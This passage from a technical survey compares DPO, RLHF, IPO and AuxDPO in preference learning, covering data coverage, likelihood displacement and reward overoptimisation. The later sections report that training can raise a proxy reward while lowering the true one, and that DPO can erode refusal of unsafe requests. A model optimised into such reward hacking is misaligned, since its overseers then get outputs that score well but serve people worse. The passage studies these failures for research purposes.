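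DPO now replaces π* with the policy under training and puts the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

L(π) = −Σ log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Training starts from the reference policy, so every implicit reward is initially zero and the predicted chance of each recorded choice is one half. Each pair pushes the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, in proportion to the predicted probability of the opposite choice. That probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 once the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and under 0.01 once it is 5 higher.

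DPO is simpler and usually more stable than RLHF because it uses only the probabilities that two models assign to the recorded responses and generates no new responses.

### What the equivalence assumes

The standard claim is that RLHF and DPO both arrive at the best policy for the reward behind people's choices. It has four premises:

- **Choices:** people choose according to Bradley–Terry.
- **Flexibility:** the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent any distribution over responses, including π*.
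- **Optimisation:** each method finds the exact optimum of its own objective, and both use the same β.
- **Data:** there are unlimited comparisons, covering every response that the reference policy might write.

Only the first premise is about people. The flexibility and optimisation premises are about the models and how developers train them, and the last premise is about data collection.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two methods can agree even if the premise about how people choose is false. DPO's loss for any policy equals the reward-modelling loss for that policy's implicit reward. If some policy had a lower DPO loss than the one RLHF reaches, its implicit reward would fit the choices better than the best-fitting reward, which is impossible. The argument does not depend on how people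 choose, but it does require that a finite best-fitting reward exists.

In the earlier Condorcet cycle, for instance, both methods leave the reference policy unchanged when the best-fitting rewards are all equal. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy when raters have different preferences, as long as both use the same β. The Bradley–Terry assumption is needed to conclude that this policy is the best one for a reward people actually have.

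Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the best policy under the penalty to give the preferred response in each pair the higher probability. This premise can easily fail. If the reference policy produces A ten times as often as B, B's reward is one unit higher and β is 1, the best policy still produces A 3.7 times as often as B. Yang and colleagues conclude that RLHF and DPO then optimise different objectives. But Azar and colleagues' proof doesn't need this premise, and with unlimited data DPO would also settle at 3.7 to 1. The example does reveal a weakness in both methods. If the reference policy strongly favours a response that people like less, the trained policy can end up favouring it too.

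The premise about flexibility is false for any real language model. According to Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, the original argument for DPO assumed a separate parameter for every prompt-response pair. A real model shares its parameters across pairs, and the reward model and the policy may differ greatly in size. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. The next section covers what happens when either model cannot represent its target.

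Optimisation is also inexact in practice. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy. If every run had reached the optimum for the same reward, those distances would have been equal.

The data premise matters because a loss doesn't determine the probabilities of responses that are missing from the comparisons. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the data compare only the first two. The comparisons fix the ratio of those two probabilities, but the third response could have almost any probability without changing the loss.

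### When a pair always goes the same way

The proof that RLHF and DPO agree requires a finite best-fitting reward, which doesn't exist if everyone prefers A to B. A's lead in reward is then infinite, which outweighs the KL penalty at any value of β, so the best policy never writes B. Azar and colleagues conclude that the penalty weakens as choices become more consistent, and has no effect when they are completely consistent.

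People rarely all agree on which of two responses is better, but the choices recorded in a dataset often do agree, because so few people judge each pair. If 80% of people prefer A to B and a developer asks three of them, all three will choose A about half the time. Developers usually ask only one person, and a single choice is always unanimous. When the recorded choices are unanimous, DPO can always reduce its loss further by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

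Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with small simulations. In one, the data contained one comparison for each pair of three responses. A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO put all its probability on A for every value of β they tried. In another, people were indifferent among 1,000 responses, so the right policy would produce each one equally often. They drew 1,000 comparisons at random, and DPO concentrated on a few responses that happened to win, even with a strong penalty.

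RLHF has the same problem in theory, but Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice because the reward model doesn't fit the data perfectly. Developers deliberately limit the fit. Ziegler and colleagues made only one pass through their comparisons to avoid overfitting. The InstructGPT team found that even one pass caused overfitting if they shuffled all the comparisons, so they processed each prompt's comparisons together. If reward model training stops when A's score is 4 higher than B's, the KL penalty still works: with β at 1, the policy's odds of writing A rather than B rise 55-fold, but B remains possible. DPO has no separate reward model to provide this protection, though developers can stop its training early.

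### IPO: estimate a win rate instead

To remedy this, Azar and colleagues change what the policy maximises. Under Bradley–Terry, a response's reward equals, up to a constant, its average log-odds of beating the responses in the data. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to its log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the preference probability directly. Let w(y) be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to a response drawn from the same source as the data. IPO maximises average w(y) minus the KL penalty. This objective has the same form as before, so its solution is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(w(y)/β). Since w(y) lies between 0 and 1, the penalty always has some effect.

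To turn this into a loss, define the policy's movement in favour of y over y′ as

h(y, y′) = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′) / π_ref(y′)).

At the optimum, h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / β for every pair. If we observed w, we could fit the policy by minimising the squared error in this equation, but the data include only whether y won (I = 1) or not (I = 0).

Azar and colleagues prove that minimising the average of (h(y, y′) − I/β)² gives the same policy. This works because h is one term for y minus one for y′. When we average over many pairs, each term is multiplied only by its own response's average result, which is its win rate.

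Each record counts twice, once with the winner first (I = 1) and once with the loser first (I = 0). Swapping the responses changes only the sign of h, so the two squared errors add up to

(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/β)² + h(y_w, y_l)² = 2(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))² + constant.

IPO's loss is therefore the sum of (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))² over the recorded pairs. A pair adds nothing to the loss when the winner's implicit reward, β times the log ratio, exceeds the loser's by exactly one half. Increasing the lead beyond that raises IPO's loss but still lowers DPO's.

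Suppose there are only two responses, the first always beats the second, and both the reference policy and the data use them equally often. If we count a response compared with itself as an even chance, their win rates are 3/4 and 1/4. IPO's optimal policy produces the first response with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, while DPO's produces it with probability 100% at both values of β.

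IPO also gives a different policy from RLHF and DPO when Bradley–Terry is true. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and equal numbers of each response in the data, the win rates are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.30. At β = 1, the IPO policy produces B 40% of the time, compared with 67% for RLHF and DPO. The order is the same, but the probabilities are closer together, so the same β is a much stronger penalty in IPO.

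IPO's main theoretical advantage is that a win rate exists whether or not people's choices fit any reward. But a response's win rate depends on which other responses it is compared with. If a developer adds many poor responses to the data, the win rates change even when Bradley–Terry holds and the underlying rewards stay the same. Azar and colleagues' proof also assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Datasets that always pair answers from two different models, as NVIDIA's does, don't strictly meet that condition.

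## When do RLHF and DPO give different results?

RLHF and DPO may give different results because no real language model can represent every distribution over responses. A model's policy class is the set of distributions it can represent by changing its parameters.

RLHF and DPO can give different results when the best policy lies outside the policy class. Within the class, RLHF optimises for the highest reward after the KL penalty, while DPO optimises for implicit rewards that best predict the recorded choices. The policy that predicts choices best may even be worse than the reference policy.

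### DPO picks the nearest reward it can express

Each policy has its own implicit rewards, so a policy class can express only some reward functions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the true reward is not one of them. They assume that people choose according to Bradley–Terry and that the data are unlimited. DPO then finds the expressible reward r that minimises

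Σ n(y, y′) KL(p*(y, y′) ‖ p_r(y, y′)).

The sum is over pairs of responses, where n(y, y′) is how often the data compare the pair, p* is the true chance that a person picks y, and p_r is r's prediction of that chance. The result follows because DPO's average loss on a pair equals this KL divergence plus a term that depends only on how people choose, so training can't change it.

DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the expressible ones, weighting errors more heavily on frequently compared pairs. If the true reward is expressible, the minimum error is zero and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the weights help determine which expressible reward DPO finds. The weights also mattered in the earlier example of fitting a reward model to a Condorcet cycle, but that was because no reward could explain people's choices, whereas here a reward explains them perfectly and the policy can't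 express it.

### An example in which more data does not help

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the reference policy writes each equally often, and β = 1. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so the reference policy has θ = 0. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, relative to C. People prefer both A and B to C, but no value of θ makes both more likely than C.

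Apart from a constant, the implicit rewards are θ for A, −θ for B and 0 for C. Each pair of responses would be best explained by a different θ:

- People pick A over C with probability σ(1), or 73%. The policy predicts σ(θ), which is right at θ = 1.
- People pick B over A with probability σ(1). The policy predicts σ(−2θ), which is right at θ = −0.5.
- People pick B over C with probability σ(2), or 88%. The policy predicts σ(−θ), which is right at θ = −2.

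If most comparisons are between A and C, DPO moves θ above zero. At θ = 0.5, the policy produces A about half the time and B less than a fifth of the time. Its average reward is (e^0.5 + 2e^(−0.5)) / (e^0.5 + e^(−0.5) + 1), or about 0.88, compared with 1 for the reference policy.

Gopalan and colleagues calculated the result for 50 comparisons of A with C and five of each remaining pair. DPO settles at θ = 0.40, with an average reward of 0.90, and the response people like best becomes the least likely. Using the exact choice probabilities gives the same θ, so noise isn't the cause, and more data in the same proportions wouldn't help. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO settles at θ = −0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17.

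The slope of DPO's loss at θ = 0 shows that DPO moves the wrong way when the number of A–C comparisons exceeds twice the number of A–B comparisons plus 1.65 times the number of B–C comparisons. If A–B and B–C comparisons are equally common, this happens once A–C comparisons make up about 65% of the data. A larger β doesn't change the direction, because the loss depends only on the product βθ. At β = 10 the policy still moves the wrong way, but a tenth as far as at β = 1.

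RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is flexible enough to learn the rewards 1, 2 and 0. With unlimited data, the reward model can learn them from either mix of comparisons, since both include every pair. The best policy in the class then has θ close to −1 and an average reward of 1.42. It writes B 67% of the time but writes C more often than A, because every policy in this class that favours B over C also favours C over A.

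With an accurate reward model, RLHF's best policy can't have a lower average reward than the reference policy. The KL penalty is zero for the reference policy and never negative, so a policy that scores at least as well after the penalty must have at least as much reward before it.

Changing the shape of DPO's loss didn't fix the problem. In the unbalanced case, IPO moved θ to 0.10, as did DPOP, a variant of DPO that discourages the policy from lowering the probability of chosen responses. Both lowered the average reward to 0.97.

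A developer might not notice any of this during training, because DPO's loss falls while the policy gets worse. Yang and colleagues argue that RLHF's failures are easier to diagnose, since developers can examine the reward model and adjust the penalty separately.

### Two sources of the difference

Shi and colleagues compare the gradients of the two objectives, which shows more generally why the methods diverge. For two responses y and y′, let Δ be their true difference in reward and Δ̂ the difference in their implicit rewards. Let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y), the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely. RLHF with an accurate reward stops where the average of

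(g(y) − g(y′)) (Δ − Δ̂)

is zero over pairs that the trained policy writes. DPO stops where the average of

(g(y) − g(y′)) (σ(Δ) − σ(Δ̂))

is zero over pairs in the data. If the policy can make Δ̂ equal Δ for every pair, both averages are zero at the same point. Otherwise some errors remain, and the two methods balance them differently. DPO averages over different pairs, and σ shrinks errors between responses whose rewards are far apart.

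Online DPO removes the first of these differences. The current policy generates new pairs during training, people or a judge compare them, and DPO updates the policy on the results. In the example, this would take θ to about −0.87 and the average reward to 1.36, close to RLHF's 1.42, with the remaining gap due to σ.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a remedy that keeps the original dataset. It adds an adjustable number δ(y) to each response's implicit reward when predicting people's choices. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express.

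Without a restriction, δ could explain every choice by itself and the policy would have no need to change. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of δ that would leave RLHF's best policy the same. When β is large, the policy stays near the reference, and rewards affect RLHF's best policy only through the sum of π_ref(y) r(y) g(y) over all responses, with g taken at the reference policy. So the restriction is

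Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) g(y) = 0.

In the example, g is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so δ must be the same for A and B. The true rewards then split into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The first part is the implicit reward at θ = −0.5, and the second is an allowed δ. Together they predict every choice correctly, so the number of comparisons of each pair no longer affects the result. AuxDPO reached θ = −0.5 and an average reward of 1.20 with both the balanced and unbalanced counts. This θ is only halfway to RLHF's best θ, because the derivation assumes a large β but β is 1 here.

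The method needs a further compromise to work on real models. The theory covers all possible responses, which greatly outnumber the model's parameters, but a training set usually contains far fewer responses than the model has parameters. The restriction may then allow only δ = 0, which is ordinary DPO. The version for large models therefore replaces the restriction with a penalty on each batch of data and adds a term to stop δ from shrinking to zero. The guarantee doesn't apply exactly to this version.

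They tested it on three open models and two datasets. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, which they turned into pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with chosen and rejected responses. They either trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest, or trained on UltraFeedback, a separate collection of comparisons made with AI feedback. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the untrained model.

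| Model | Training data | MMLU-Pro: DPO | MMLU-Pro: AuxDPO | RewardBench 2: DPO | RewardBench 2: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same dataset | 57.1 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 8.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Same dataset | 39.6 | 45.8 | 77.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | UltraFeedback | 6.3 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Same dataset | 53.1 | 61.8 | 55.1 | 65.3 |
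| Qwen3 0.6B | UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 22.2 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO was more accurate than DPO in all 12 comparisons, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them. Accuracy here measures only how often the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. A model can rank two responses correctly and still write something worse than either. The theory concerns the average reward of what the model writes, which this measure doesn't capture.

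In a more direct test, Llama 3.1 8B generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions. It began at 25.4% correct. After training on UltraFeedback, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. This is better evidence that AuxDPO helps, but it measures whether answers are correct, not whether people like them. The experiments also didn't include RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF that motivated it.

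In further runs, they trained only some of each model's layers. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained just the last layer or a small set of added weights, as one would expect if a restricted policy class is the problem. But it also needs more memory. In the 8B runs, the software reserved about 81 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

### Which of the two models is too weak?

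RLHF's reward model may also be unable to represent the true reward. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO in four cases, according to whether the reward model can do so and whether the policy model can represent the optimal policy. They assume Bradley–Terry choices, unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Case | Better method | Online DPO |
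|---|---|---|
| Both adequate | Neither; both reach the best policy | Reaches the same policy, possibly by a faster route |
| Policy class too weak | RLHF, or a tie | Doesn't always close the gap |
| Reward class too weak | DPO, or a tie | Not needed, since DPO already reaches the best policy |
| Both too weak | A tie if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win | Can beat both |

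When both are adequate, online DPO can follow nearly the same path as RLHF if the developer chooses suitable pairs of responses. In the scheme that Shi and colleagues analyse, some pairs come from the current policy. The rest combine a response from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference with one from a version pulled back towards it. This partly compensates for σ, but the approximation gets worse as differences in reward grow.

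Their example of a weak policy class is equivalent to the one-parameter policy above, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and equal numbers of each comparison. Comparisons of A with C push θ up exactly as much as comparisons of B with C push it down, so DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged at any β. RLHF can move θ far in either direction, which makes C and one of A or B rare. At β = 0.1, this raises the average reward from 0.67 to nearly 1. At β = 1, the penalty outweighs the gain, so RLHF also leaves the reference policy unchanged.

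Collecting new preference pairs during training doesn't necessarily break this symmetry. In a numerical check with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO stopped at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO.

To illustrate a weak reward class, Shi and colleagues restrict the reward model instead of the policy. The reward model must score C halfway between A and B, while the policy can be any distribution. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO doesn't have this restriction and finds the best policy, which at β = 1 produces C 16% of the time, compared with 33% under RLHF.

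If the reward model class and the policy class are both too weak but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO fit the same reward to the same choices and end with the same policy. Online DPO can then do better, because it fits the reward on responses generated by the current policy. But the comparison favours online DPO, which receives new judgments during training, while RLHF's reward model is fitted only once. RLHF can also collect new comparisons and refit its reward model.

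When the reward model class can express more rewards than the policy class, or the reverse, either RLHF or DPO can perform better. Shi and colleagues prove this with rather artificial cases, including one in which the reward model can represent only a single function. These cases rule out a general ranking of the two methods, but they don't show how often each would perform better in practice.

They do give a reason to expect the policy to be the weaker model. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so its probability for the first token must already reflect the rewards of all the ways the response might continue, and how likely the reference policy makes each one. This is a more complicated function than the reward itself, so a policy may fail to represent it even when a reward model of the same size can represent the reward. It may also explain why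 InstructGPT could use a reward model much smaller than its policy. (A later section considers a related explanation, that judging a response is easier than writing one.)

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as a substitute for people's true preferences. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened RLHF's reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They ran each comparison of RLHF with online DPO three times.

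RLHF did better when only the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak and also when both were, though the researchers attribute the latter result to a particularly poor reward model. When neither was weakened, RLHF's advantage grew as they increased the reward scale from 0.4 to 4, which the analysis of σ predicts.

These results fit the theory, but the test conditions favoured it. In the runs with a strong reward, RLHF used the true reward itself, so those runs don't show that a reward model could have learned that reward from comparisons. The researchers also replaced PPO with a more stable regression on reward differences, and PPO might behave differently.

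### When comparisons are scarce

Even if RLHF's reward model and DPO's policy can both represent their targets, one may need more data than the other to learn its target. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the policy's log-probabilities are, up to a constant, a weighted sum of d_P features. With n comparisons, the estimation error in the policy's average reward is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Both methods also lose some reward to this penalty, and the loss grows with β.

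With β fixed, DPO's error seems to shrink faster than RLHF's as n grows, but the loss from the penalty remains. The best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), which gives a total error of the same order. The comparison then depends on which model has fewer features to learn. If the policy has 100 times as many as the reward model, DPO's error is on the order of ten times RLHF's. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove, while DPO can reduce the corresponding error by lowering β.

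Shi and colleagues find a gap between RLHF and DPO even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of features, d. In their example, a response consists of two tokens, and only k of the d features affect the reward for the first token. The reward model only has to estimate those k weights. DPO's policy must also account for the reward that the second token is likely to bring, which can depend on all d features, so DPO has to estimate many weights.

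An ℓ1 penalty makes use of this sparsity when fitting the reward model. It penalises the total absolute size of the weights, which pushes unhelpful ones to zero. The reward model's error, measured as the mean squared error in reward differences, is then at most of order √(k log d / n), apart from a term for the desired confidence. DPO's error is at least of order d/n in the worst case, however one estimates the policy's weights.

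The bound for DPO is larger than the bound for reward learning only when n is below about d²/(k log d). With 4,096 features, of which ten matter, this threshold is about 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. At 10,000 comparisons, the bounds without their constants are 0.41 for DPO and 0.09 for reward learning. At a million, they are 0.004 and 0.009. Above the threshold, reward learning's proven advantage disappears but does not reverse, because a reward model fitted without the ℓ1 penalty also has an error of at most order d/n.

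RLHF's proven advantage is narrower for the policies themselves. Its shortfall in penalised reward is at most of order (k log d / n)^(1/4), while DPO's is at least of order d/n, ignoring data-dependent factors. In the same example, DPO's lower bound exceeds RLHF's upper bound only when there are fewer than about 15,000 comparisons.

The proof also assumes that the weights for the second token are fixed at their correct values, that every response in the data repeats the same token twice, and that the reference policy's choice of second token doesn't depend on the first. The usual reward-model loss also has no ℓ1 penalty. So the result shows that DPO can need more data than reward learning, but the threshold isn't a reliable prediction for real models.

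Shi and colleagues also tested whether reward models need less data than DPO in practice. They trained GPT-2 Large either with DPO or as a reward model, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. One set of comparisons recorded which response was better overall, and another recorded which was safer. On both, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. The experiment supports the claim, but it doesn't test whether sparsity is the reason, because nobody knows how sparse the reward is in these data.

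When data are limited, the choice of pairs matters even if the policy class is adequate. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) analyses how far DPO's policy falls short of RLHF's best policy. Near that best policy, errors in some combinations of parameters reduce the penalised reward much more than errors in others, and each comparison gives information about only some combinations. The paper derives a single measure of how well a set of pairs covers the combinations where errors reduce reward most. This measure gives an upper limit on DPO's shortfall and, up to constants, a lower limit on the shortfall of any method using the same comparisons. Developers could therefore use it to decide which pairs to send to raters.

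## How much of the space of responses must the data cover?

Raters judge only a tiny share of the responses a model could write, and training then moves the policy towards responses outside that share. Suppose longer answers always won in the data, but no answer exceeded 300 words. The reward model may then give a 2,000-word answer an even higher score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use a similar example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and report that policies in their other experiments did write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

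Such errors don't average out, because training favours the responses that the model overrates, as Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* DPO can also move the policy beyond the data, because any probability that the compared responses lose goes to responses nobody compared.

### Global and local coverage

Coverage limits how far a policy can go beyond the data. Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the source of the data produces response y. The data cover a policy π with constant C if

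π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C

for every prompt and response. If C is 5, the policy writes no response more than five times as often as the source does. A reward model with a mean squared error of 0.01 on the source's responses then has an error of at most 0.05 on the policy's.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare two versions of this condition, with the reference policy as the source:

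- **Global coverage** requires one constant, C_glo, that works for every possible policy, including one that always writes the reference policy's least likely response.
- **Local coverage** requires a constant, C_loc, only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

DPO provably needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. Let e be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. The shortfall in penalised reward is at most of order C_glo √e for DPO and C_loc √e for RLHF, where C_glo and C_loc are the global and local coverage constants.

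RLHF needs less coverage than DPO because it applies the KL penalty to responses generated by the current policy. After the penalty, its best policy scores at least as high as the reference policy, so β times the divergence can't exceed the gain in learned reward. If every score lies between −R and R, that gain is at most 2R, and the divergence is at most 2R/β. DPO has no such limit because it calculates log ratios only for the recorded responses.

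### How DPO can leave the data

Song and colleagues' counterexample has three responses. With numbers filled in, it goes as follows:

1. The reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, so the data compare only A and B. Their rewards are 1 and 2, and β is 1.
2. The best policy writes A 27% of the time, B 73% and C never.
3. Now multiply the probabilities of A and B by e^(−0.1), which lowers them to 24% and 66%. The remaining 10% has to go to C.
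4. Both implicit rewards fall by 0.1. The squared error on the data is only 0.01, and B still leads A by exactly 1, so DPO's loss is the same as for the best policy.
5. The new policy sometimes writes a response that the reference policy never writes, so its KL divergence is infinite and its penalised reward is −∞.

Azar and colleagues' earlier example also left a third response unconstrained, but this one shows that DPO can fail even if its implicit rewards are almost exactly right wherever there are data. A model trained with RLHF would never produce C here, provided the reward model can't give C an infinite score. That assumption is mild, since developers usually clip or normalise rewards.

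The infinity is an artefact, since a real language model gives every text a nonzero probability. If the reference policy gave C a probability of one in a billion, the divergence would be about 1.8. Gopalan and colleagues also doubt that DPO would produce such a policy, because the proof shows only that one exists.

But a small experiment suggests that training can do something similar. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to choose paths through a small tree, using one comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant with a different loss, all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data.

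Even global coverage is not enough for DPO if the policy class is limited. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, C_glo was only 3, and DPO still made the policy worse. Song and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the implicit rewards are accurate on the data, and a limited policy class can make that impossible.

Neither condition is much use when applied literally to text. The book task described earlier has more than 10^112 possible continuations, so the reference policy must give some of them a probability below 10^(−112), and C_glo must exceed 10^112. Local coverage is hardly better, because a policy at a KL divergence of 1 from the reference policy could write one of those continuations 0.4% of the time, more than 10^109 times as often as the reference policy does. The theorems give a reason for RLHF to be safer than DPO, but they don't show how much safer.

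As in reward modelling, shared features can make up for missing comparisons. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. The best response was not among those 50, yet both DPO and a reinforcement learning method made it more likely. In another simulation, the responses shared no features and the data covered half of them. DPO made the other half more likely on average, although the data contained no information about which of them were good.

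### Likelihood displacement

DPO can widen the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses while making both responses less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss.

Their simplest test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely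 included "No" and "Never". When they trained for "Yes" over "No", most of the shifted probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

This happens because a model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and a vector for the text so far. DPO pushes the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen token "No" is (1, 0), the rejected token "Never" is (2, 1), and "Yes" is (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −1), and a step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +1. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. The subtraction largely cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, so the push may have little to do with the meaning of either.

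For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, with a different range of scores in each group. The more similar the pairs were, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the least similar group it rose. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict these changes.

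Displacement can partly undo safety training. In one experiment, researchers took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two answers to every prompt, and used DPO to favour refusals. In over 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts.

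Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less.

A fall in the chosen responses' probability isn't always a bad sign, because it matters which responses become more likely instead. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble the reference policy's own output. Averaged over that output, log(π / π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, such responses must therefore become less likely on average when the policy moves away from the reference in any direction. In their experiments, quality rose at first as these probabilities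 fell, then declined.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one. Measuring it with human raters would take a very large number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

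They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score followed

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and R = d(a − b log d) for PPO,

where a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b). The team chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

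Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in methods without a reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted them well. Runs with a weak penalty often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The decline was smaller with IPO and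 in larger models. Within each model size, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had no clear relationship with the win rate, so a developer couldn't rely on it to decide when to stop training.

More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no method can raise the average reward by more than

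σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), further movement has nothing to gain from the data. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful divergence and raises the ceiling on reward by about 40%.

They tested this in an updated version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Log M fitted almost as well as √(log M). The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though less tightly.

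These results suggest that the point at which overoptimisation begins rises only slowly with more data. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and they tested n only up to 8,192, a divergence of about 8. Trained policies often go much further. In Song and colleagues' summarisation runs, DPO reached divergences of 45 and 69. Gao and colleagues caution, however, that divergences aren't comparable across methods, since PPO needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

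### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a distance d into k rounds. Each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), so the total is

d(a − b log d + b log k),

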